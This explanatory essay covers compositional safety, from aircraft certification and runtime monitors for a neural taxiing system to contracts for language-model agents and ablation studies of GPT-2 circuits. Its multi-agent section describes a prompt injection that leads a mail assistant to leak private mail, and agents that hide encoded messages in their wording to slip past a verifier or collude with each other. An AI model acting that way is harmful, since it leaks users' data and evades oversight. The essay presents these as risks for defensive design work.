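The safety of an aircraft can't be calculated by adding up results for its parts. Rushby (2011) explains in *Composing Safe Systems* that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes and engines, and not their components. Engineers are good at predicting what a system will do most of the time from what its parts do. But safety has to hold all the time, and when it fails, investigators generally find an interaction that nobody expected. A regulator therefore has to consider the components together, in a specific system.

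Some unexpected interactions between components happen through connections that nobody planned. On older aircraft, the autopilot and the flight management system had separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data but could not stop the other system from calculating. On newer aircraft, many functions share computers and networks, so engineers use partitioning, in which special operating systems and network hardware keep each function's memory, processor time and messages separate. A configuration of many megabytes specifies which functions may interact.

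Partitioning alone can only stop information from flowing where it shouldn't. Rushby gives the example of a system where secret data can reach an unclassified network only through a sanitizer, a program that removes whatever must stay secret. Partitioning ensures that nothing bypasses the sanitizer, but someone still has to show that the sanitizer works.

Other unexpected interactions happen through planned connections, as when a component sends data that the receiver can't handle. Contracts address these, but people who design components for general use don't know what they will connect to, so they would need luck or great foresight to write assumptions and guarantees that fit together. Rushby suggests using automated tools early in the design to help calculate the weakest assumption under which a component works.

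He demonstrates this on a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker shuts the pair down if their results differ. The pair fails if both processors make the same mistake, but an automated search also found a failure in which both work correctly. The device that distributes the input garbles it into two different wrong values that give the same result. For example, if the processors square their input and receive 2 and −2 instead of 3, both output 4 and the checker detects no difference. The designers can fix this by sending the inputs to the checker as well. They must still assume that the distributor never sends the same wrong value to both processors, and whoever uses the pair has to judge whether that assumption is likely enough to hold.

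To certify components separately, regulators would need dependable partitioning, contracts that fully state the components' assumptions, and a way to calculate how the components behave together. In 2011, Rushby considered separate certification generally infeasible for critical properties and proposed it as a research topic.

### A neural network that steers an airplane

Contracts are harder to use when nobody can specify what a component should do. In Boeing's experimental taxiing system, a camera photographs the taxiway, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. No one can list the correct output for every possible photograph, let alone prove that the network produces it.

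Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore model only the controller and the plane's motion, leaving out the camera and the network. They first confirm that the plane stays safe if the estimates are perfect. Then they allow any estimates and compute the weakest assumption, which describes exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the plane safe. With three distance bands and three headings, the model of the controller and plane has 99 states, while the assumption, stated in terms of the estimates alone, has only 7. With 101 distance bands, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and a laptop computes the assumption in 82 seconds.

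The network can make many mistakes without endangering the plane. If the plane is to the right of the centre line and pointing further right, only one of the nine possible estimates is correct, but three are safe, because all three make the controller turn left.

This completes step 1 of the rule. Step 2 would be a proof that the network satisfies the assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studies automatic landing, points out that such assumptions take no account of the actual network, so computing one doesn't show that any real network meets it. (Attempts to build proofs from an interpretation of a network's internals come in a later section.)

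Păsăreanu and colleagues replace step 2 with a monitor that checks the estimates as the plane moves and aborts if they violate the assumption. In their model, the plane with the monitor never breaks either safety requirement. However, the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Aborting is acceptable on a taxiway, where a plane can stop. A plane about to land would need some other response, and someone would have to prove that it was safe.

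In a companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate how likely the plane is to break the requirements. They replace the camera and network with a table of error probabilities estimated from 11,108 labelled photographs. TaxiNet chose the correct distance band, out of five, for 62% of the photographs and the correct heading, out of three, for 70%. When the plane pointed right, the network reported this 52% of the time and "straight ahead" 38% of the time. A check on the network's internal activations rejected 18% of the photographs. Accuracy on the rest was 66% for distance and 76% for heading, and the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway fell.

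The calculation assumes that the photographs represent what the camera will see, and that conditions never change. It also treats errors at successive moments as independent once the plane's position is known, which could make it too optimistic. Suppose the plane points right during five readings in a row. According to the table, the probability that the network reports "straight ahead" all five times is 0.377<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.8%. If a low sun causes the error and stays where it is, the probability could be close to 38%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of photographs, but could do so for only four steps of the plane's journey within two hours of computing.

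### Contracts for language-model agents

A language model is far larger than TaxiNet and has no full specification either, so several recent projects attach contracts to the agent's actions. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition and adds rules about the order of calls. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) places a checker between the agent and its tools, and the checker executes a call only if a valid proof shows that the call respects the contract. This works even if the agent is malicious, because the proof is about the call, not the agent's reasoning. The method covers one agent under one contract, and it can't help if the contract states the wrong requirement.

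No program can check exactly whether a plan matches what a user meant, so for such requirements a contract can offer only a probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care robot with three layers of checks: on its plan, on its surroundings and on its movements. If the layers work with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub>, all three work with a probability of at least

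p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub> − 2

however their failures are related. Three layers at 0.99 give at least 0.97. The limit soon becomes useless as reliability falls, and Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, note that four components at 0.75 give a limit of 0.

Engineers often multiply the probabilities instead, which assumes that failures are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption by giving 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two copies of a small model, Mistral Small 24B. The first copy handed its work to the second, and fixed code scored the results. The first copy failed on 39% of the tasks and the second on 37%.

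| | If failures were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies succeed | 38% | 60% |
| Both copies fail | 15% | 36% |

A chain in which both copies must succeed is therefore more reliable than we would estimate by multiplying their success rates. A backup arrangement, in which one success is enough, would be less reliable than we would estimate by multiplying their failure rates if the copies failed together this often, so the danger is in using a second copy as a backup or a reviewer. Bhardwaj and colleagues advise against multiplying for any components that share a model, although their proof shows that multiplying is the cautious choice for a chain of two whose failures tend to coincide.

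Some of the overlap could arise because the second copy worked from the first one's output. But copies that never saw each other's output still failed together on about 84% of the tasks on which either failed, compared with 90% in the chain. With a different company's model second in the chain, the figure was 79%. These models failed often, and the percentages may be quite different for stronger ones.

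Someone also has to prove that a combination rule is correct. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes software that automatically combines safety scores as developers assemble a system. For two models that vote, the paper suggests a conservative rule of taking the lower robustness score, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But if the scores are the shares of inputs that each model gets right under attack, both models may be right on only 40% of inputs. The vote would be tied on the rest, and if every tie went to the wrong answer, the pair could score only 0.4.

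Teams of agents are also harder to check because agents can mislead one another. Bensalem and colleagues' first layer checks that a plan fits what an authorised person asked for, but it doesn't certify messages from other agents. They call extending their approach to several agents the most important unfinished work in the field.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities apart

In Spera's counterexample, two individually safe agents reach a forbidden result by pooling their capabilities. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), proposes to control such pooling by building AI systems from agents with narrow limits on information, computing power, authority and tools. The agents would exchange information only through explicit interfaces, where a person or program can log, filter or block it.

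Hyland and colleagues' clearest example is an assistant that reads private mail, browses the web and sends messages. A web page may contain instructions to send the mail to a stranger, and an agent with all three abilities might follow them. Their design would have one agent summarise the private data, another read web pages in isolation and a third send only approved content, with a verifier controlling what passes between them. A leak would then require a failure at an interface, not just a bad decision by one model. The leak would also leave messages that a monitor could inspect, whereas a single model might plan the whole leak internally.

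This is a good reason to expect fewer leaks, but Hyland and colleagues don't report an experiment that measures the effect, and they list benchmarks against single models among the open problems. They also accept that contracts on the components do not in general imply safety for the system, and they call modularity without theorems about composition "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee".

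A short program can enforce an interface rule such as "send messages only to addresses on this list", and the contract methods described above suit rules of that kind. Judging whether a summary reveals something private usually takes a person or a language model, because it depends on what the summary means. A language model used as the verifier reads private data, reads text that a stranger may have influenced, and decides what leaves the system, which is much the same dangerous combination that the design was supposed to break up. As with Rushby's sanitizer, the architecture can ensure that nothing bypasses the verifier, but not that the verifier works. If the verifier runs on the same model as the other agents, it may also miss what they miss, so Hyland and colleagues ask for diversity among models, data and tools.

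Even a careful verifier can miss information hidden in permitted text. If an agent can choose among 16 equally acceptable wordings, each message can carry 4 bits to a reader who knows the code, and 32 messages can carry a 128-bit encryption key. Hyland and colleagues list such hidden messages as a risk of their proposal, along with agents colluding or recombining capabilities through delegation.

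The design also protects only against combinations that someone has identified. The combination of private data, untrusted text and outside communication is well known, but no complete list exists for every kind of harm. Thirty capabilities form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and designers can't block them all because useful work depends on many of them. A mail assistant, for example, has to read private mail, open messages from strangers and send replies. Dividing these jobs among agents moves the combination from one agent to the team, so the interfaces between agents have to control it. A list can also become outdated, since an agent that writes and runs code may build a tool that its designers withheld.

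An incomplete list of harms is still useful against the ones it includes. Blocking a forbidden transfer enforces a safety property, the kind of property for which the composition rules work best. But this doesn't mean that anyone could approve such a system by checking its agents and interfaces one at a time. Aircraft designers already separate functions and specify in detail which ones may interact, yet when Rushby wrote, the regulator still insisted on examining the whole airplane.

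## Experiments that disable attention heads one at a time and together

Nobody has written a specification of what each attention head in a language model should do and how the heads connect, so researchers estimate a head's contribution by ablation. They disable the head by zeroing or replacing its output, then measure how much worse the model does. They usually test one head at a time.

A model's scores with one attention head disabled at a time may not predict its score with several disabled together. Suppose a model scores 1 point for a correct answer and relies on two heads, A and B, either of which is enough to produce that answer. Disabling A or B alone leaves the score at 1, but disabling both lowers it to 0.

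| | Either head is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Removing A alone costs | 0 | 1 |
| Removing B alone costs | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the single costs | 0 | 2 |
| Removing both costs | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

If either head is enough, disabling one at a time leaves the score unchanged, so both heads look unimportant. Two heads that do nothing would give the same results, but disabling both of them would still leave the score unchanged, while disabling both redundant heads would lower it. If the model needs both heads, disabling either one lowers the score by 1 point. Adding those two results predicts a drop of 2 points when both are disabled, but the score can fall by only 1.

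### The circuit that picks the right name

Researchers have studied these effects most closely in a task called indirect object identification. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 144 attention heads in 12 layers.

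The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the number a model gives to a possible next word before it turns these numbers into probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its output with its average output on similar sentences that contain three different names. This removes the information that one name occurs twice but keeps the grammar. They did not set the output to zero because later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output.

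A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. The one that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads, 16 of which carry out three steps:

1. Nine heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Four heads, the S-inhibition heads, use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

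Two "negative name movers" counteract the last step by lowering the logit of the correct name, perhaps because this limits the penalty when the model is wrong.

To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues disabled the three they had found, all at once. To their surprise, the score fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name. Wang and colleagues added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit as backup name movers, though only four of them closely resembled name movers in the intact model.

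When Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads and disabled the other 118, the model retained 87% of its score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers did comparably well, so this test could not show that the backups mattered.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. The intact model scored 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered the score by only 0.28, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, so they could not respond, the score fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together lowered the score by 1.9 times the sum of the single effects.

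### Why removing a head often costs little

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for such behaviour, though it may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

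McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its outputs on other prompts and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer at the end of the residual stream. The total effect is how far that logit falls when later layers can change their outputs in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage to one layer could also disrupt the layers after it.

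In one example, the researchers disabled the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less once the attention layer stopped promoting that answer. In the middle of the network, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

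Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single heads while models from several families processed ordinary text, because disabling a whole layer is a drastic change and factual prompts are a narrow sample. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, and disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely, even for the same head. It could be negligible on one word and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, in which case the model did better without the head.

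Part of the repair comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which increases the remaining components' contributions to the logits. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect.

Self-repair can also happen because a later component stops offsetting the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, which leaves 0.3. Removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Removing the neuron alone raises the logit by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The interaction is therefore 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7, even though no component has taken over another's function.

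The negative name movers in GPT-2 small work like this neuron. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) replaced the input these heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences containing other names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to both names in the sentence, so they no longer singled out the correct one for suppression.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. They argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually opposition that was already present and has weakened. They point out that disabling a component gives only one measurement, which cannot distinguish a part that switches on after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to a signal.

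In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each judging statements true or false, the researchers gradually weakened and then reversed the output of one or two neurons that carry much of the signal for the verdict. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded in proportion, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded in proportion, all by opposing the signal.

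This is good evidence that lifted opposition is common, but not that it explains all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity, and 13 of them did not clearly follow the rule. Gong and colleagues' measurements also fit a gradual response, since the backups together already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and responded more strongly as more name movers were missing.

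Self-repair may be weaker in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, on the name task. In each model, they disabled enough of the heads that retrieve the name to remove 0.5 of direct contribution. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network added back about 0.55, so the score rose slightly. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the loss remained. The smallest model had much more suppression that could be removed, since its suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest.

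Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten of these heads in the smallest model, using deliberately crude settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the score fell by only 0.54. A developer who compressed a model to make it cheaper to run and checked only the score would underestimate the damage, and might wrongly expect a larger model to tolerate the same treatment.

### Removing a head and restoring it

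Self-repair is only one of the ways a head's score can depend on the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows this for activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activation with the one it has on another input. They pair a clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, with a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. They can then patch activations from the clean prompt into the model's run on the corrupted prompt, or the reverse.

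- Noising: they run the model on the clean prompt, give one head its activation from the corrupted prompt, and measure how far the score falls. This is the head's removal score.
- Denoising: they run the model on the corrupted prompt, give one head its activation from the clean prompt, and measure how far the score rises. This is the head's restoration score.

If either of two heads is enough for a task, removing one doesn't affect performance, but restoring one when both are missing fully recovers it. If the model needs both heads, it fails the task when one is removed, and restoring only one when both are missing doesn't help. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*) therefore recommend noising (removal) to find heads that work only together and denoising (restoration) to find heads that can replace each other.

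The two scores can be far apart in a real model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) had a restoration score of +2.575, the highest of all 144 heads, and a removal score of only +0.294.

Four runs of the model are enough to calculate the difference. Let Y(head, rest) be the score from one run, where "head" is 1 if the head's activation comes from the clean prompt and 0 if it comes from the corrupted one, and "rest" is defined the same way for the input to the rest of the model.

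removal score = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

restoration score = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

INT = removal score − restoration score = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

INT is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. For L9H9 it is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, because the head adds much less when the rest of the model also has the clean prompt. In the two-head examples, INT has the opposite sign to the interaction in the table's last row, because INT measures how much more a head contributes when the other is present, and the table measures how much more it contributes when the other is gone.

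Researchers usually rank heads by their removal scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how well this ranking agrees with the ranking by restoration scores. An agreement of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Change that corrupts the prompt | Model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
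| Picking the right name | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Picking the right name | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Picking the right name | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Giving an end year after the start year | Start year becomes 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Giving an end year after the start year | Start year becomes 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

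*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports that, in all five cases it covers, restoring a circuit's activations and zeroing the same circuit gave clearly different estimates of its effect.

Each ranking misses heads that belong to the name circuit. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by restoration score, but between 15th and 128th by removal score. All nine heads that detect the repeated name rank in the top 26 by removal score, but only one does by restoration score. Restoring one detector has little effect when the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, because the other heads then lack the input they need.

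### How the residual stream produces the interaction

The residual stream carries a head's output together with the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these other outputs the head's bypass. When a researcher patches the head, the bypass still carries information from the original prompt, and the later layers receive the patched output mixed with the bypass. Because these layers are non-linear, the effect of changing the head depends on what the bypass contains.

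Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the interaction:

INT = δ<sub>head</sub><sup>T</sup> H δ<sub>bypass</sub>

Here δ<sub>head</sub> is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ<sub>bypass</sub> is the change in the bypass, and H, a matrix of second derivatives, is the average curvature of the later computation.

For example, suppose the stream holds a single number z, which is 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the later layers compute z<sup>2</sup>. If the clean prompt adds 1 through the head and 2 through the bypass, z is 3 and the result is 9. The result is 4 with only the bypass on the clean prompt, 1 with only the head, and 0 with neither. INT is therefore 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4. Halving the changes through both the head and the bypass reduces INT to 1. If the later layers computed 3z instead, the original four results would be 9, 6, 3 and 0, and INT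 would be 0.

INT is therefore 0 if changing the prompt does not affect the head or does not affect the bypass, or if the later layers simply add the two effects. It is close to 0 in many of the artificial models that researchers use to check their methods. The tool Tracr turns short programs into transformers whose workings are known in advance, and it keeps each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. A method for finding circuits can do well on these models without being tested on the interactions in a trained model.

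Even when INT is 0, the effect of removing two components together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the head that adds 1 and the neuron that subtracts 0.7 in response both output 0 on the corrupted prompt. Everything here is linear and INT is 0 for each component, yet the interaction between the two removals is 0.7 because the neuron depends on the head, and finding that dependence requires removing both.

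### Adding up the effects of many heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a formula for removing any set of heads. For three heads it reads:

cost(A, B, C) = cost(A) + cost(B) + cost(C) + xINT(A, B) + xINT(A, C) + xINT(B, C) + xINT(A, B, C)

The effect of removing a single head is its removal score, which equals its restoration score plus its INT. The xINT of a pair is the same interaction as in the two-head table. The xINT of three heads is the effect of removing all three, minus their individual removal scores and the xINT of each pair. Larger sets also have a term for every group of four or more heads.

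The formula is exact for any model, but only because its terms include every departure from additivity. It describes the effect of disabling heads together but can't predict that effect using the scores from disabling each head alone.

The interaction terms can be large. On the 1,000 pairs of prompts, removing the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered GPT-2 small's score by 4.75, and removing the 118 heads outside it lowered the score by 1.44. If these effects simply added, removing all 144 heads would lower the score by 6.19. It actually lowered the score by 3.68, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.5.

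Removing every head did less harm than removing the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is present, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is absent, so removing them then raises the score by 1.08. Anyone who had tested these heads only in the intact model would have expected their removal to lower the score.

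Because components interact, the damage from removing two together can also exceed the sum of their separate effects. In the task of giving an end year, removing one early layer of neurons lowered performance by 0.374 and removing the next lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. An earlier study had described these layers mostly as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it. If they formed only a chain, removing both should have done less damage than the sum, so the second layer apparently does some of the same work as the first.

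### Similar prompts and useful interactions

INT shrinks as the prompts get closer, so comparing only very similar prompts reduces the problem, as the first rows of the agreement table show. But this also limits what the experiment can reveal. If the corrupted prompt only swaps Mary and John, one name still occurs twice, and a ranking by removal score leaves out four heads that help to detect the repetition. One of these heads ranks second of 144 when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. Small interactions therefore show that the two scores agree for that comparison, but we can infer little from them about what the heads would do under a larger change.

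Vaidyanathan and colleagues would rather measure interactions than remove them. They compare this with a medical study that found drinking alcohol made a stomach infection more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones. An average over all ages would have hidden both effects. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and the backups that resemble them have negative INT, while the heads that detect repetition have positive INT, so the sign is a clue to what a head does.

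The sign of INT is only a clue, however. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers have negative INT, but removing the name movers hardly affects them. Another backup, L10H2, has an INT of only −0.07, yet its removal score rises from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers are removed. INT compares a head with the rest of the model as a whole, so it does not identify which other heads that head depends on. The researchers could interpret the signs because Wang and colleagues had already disabled heads in groups and worked out their roles, which nobody has done for most behaviours of most models.

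Rough scores are enough for some purposes, such as finding a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that this only requires separating important heads from unimportant ones, and that partial self-repair seldom changes which heads stand out because a few matter far more than the rest. But a developer who wants to disable several heads to stop an unwanted behaviour needs to know their joint effect.

### The cost of testing every combination

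A set of n heads has 2<sup>n</sup> subsets. That is about 67 million for the 26 heads of the name circuit and about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A computer that tested 1,000 subsets per second would take 19 hours for the circuit and about 7 × 10<sup>32</sup> years for the whole model. Exhaustive tests are therefore practical only for small groups of components, such as the neurons in the next section. Testing only pairs takes little compute, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but it misses any effect that appears only when three or more heads are disabled.

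Testing a sample of subsets can be falsely reassuring. Wang and colleagues removed sets of heads from their circuit and from the full model and compared the results, which should match if the circuit includes everything relevant. The results matched fairly well for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But when the researchers built sets one head at a time to maximize the mismatch, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

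Gong and colleagues propose a more efficient search for backup heads. They remove a known set of heads, such as the three name movers, and measure how much more each remaining head matters after the removal. This takes 284 measurements for GPT-2 small. They prove that some such comparison is necessary, because a backup that does nothing until another head fails can look the same as an irrelevant head whenever heads are tested one at a time on the intact model.

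The method ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that tests only the intact model. But it depends on removing the right heads first. When the researchers started by removing other sets of three heads, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. In tests on four kinds of mechanism, including the name movers, the rank agreement between the method's scores and how much repair each head actually carried out was usually positive but averaged only 0.12. Because the method tests the remaining heads one at a time, it can also miss a backup that responds only after another backup has failed.

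## Experiments on whether a group of neurons or a circuit explains a behaviour

Removing a group of components can show that a behaviour depends on them. Researchers usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that the group holds a particular piece of information, or that it is the mechanism behind the behaviour. Several recent experiments test whether the usual evidence supports such conclusions.

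### Why a single neuron is an awkward part

In large language models, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept often involves several neurons. This makes it hard to learn what a network represents by examining its neurons one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that some neurons stand for a single concept but that such neurons seem to be rare in these models. The paper's explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if only a few of the concepts occur at once.

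*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons. One way to fit the colours in is to give each a pair of values, equally spaced around a circle:

| Colour | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a colour, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by that colour's entry in the table, adds the two products and sets negative results to zero. If only red is present, the result is 1 for red and 0 for the others. If red and green are present, the result is 0.5 for each. If all three are present, the values cancel and the network detects nothing. The code therefore works well only when colours rarely occur together. Neuron 1 responds to all three colours but has the same value for green and blue, so nobody could tell those two apart by studying it alone.

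*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily researchers can misinterpret a neuron. They gave BERT, an early Google language model, sentences from four collections and read the ten that activated each neuron most. Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs when they used questions from the website Quora. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

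Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the neurons. Each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections of sentences. The researchers attribute these results partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the top ten tend to resemble one another for any direction. They also found evidence that some directions track a concept across collections, and they recommend testing any interpretation on more than one collection.

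Neurons can still be useful parts when researchers study them in groups. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write "The parents are" rather than "The parents is". About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of this preference when they set the other neurons to their average activations. Researchers need about as many units when they use sparse-autoencoder features, a newer way of dividing a network that the next section covers. A small group of neurons can therefore control a behaviour, but this doesn't yet show what those neurons represent.

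### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire tested a group of 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* in Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B. The intact model answered a riddle about the film with "Scar". When Goodfire removed the 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset of several 12-neuron groups in smaller models.

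One experiment used ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B mainly by how much zeroing them lowered the margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The groups passed the usual checks:

- Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it.
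- The effects were almost perfectly additive. Summing the effects of single neurons accounted for 99% of the variation among subsets (R² = 0.99), and no pair had a noticeable interaction.
- The effects carried over to reworded questions and to ten new ones, where the margin fell by 24%.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the ones they had on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. If the neurons had encoded Paris as the answer, activations from a question about Sweden should have reduced the margin. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, typically differing by 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer any of these questions, so the effect of zeroing them wasn't evidence that they stored the answer.

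Additivity is therefore not enough to make an interpretation right, because it describes how the neurons' effects combine, not what the neurons represent. Adding the 12 separate effects would have correctly predicted how removing any subset changed the margin, but this doesn't show that the neurons store a fact about Paris. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal that this claim was wrong either, because it shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than others.

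The other experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), copied the activations of 12 neurons into its run on the full question, and checked whether the model now ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
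| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers that 12 chosen neurons flipped | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers that 12 random neurons flipped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median size of the smallest subset that flipped the answer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flipped the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The same 12 neurons had much less effect on the other questions, even with activations from the matching first step. However, activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin substantially, so part of the effect was disruption unrelated to Simba.

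The last row of the table shows that the 12 neurons do not always form a single indispensable unit, but it is not evidence of two separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so the group contains two non-overlapping sets that can each flip it. If the margin is 3, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share some. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Non-overlapping sets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger one, although Yavuz chose the dividing line of 4 after seeing some of the data.

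The experiments were small, and Yavuz's selection method favoured neurons with strong individual effects. It may therefore have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

### Different circuits for the same task

A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many different circuits in it reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could be validly interpreted as several different sequences of logical steps.

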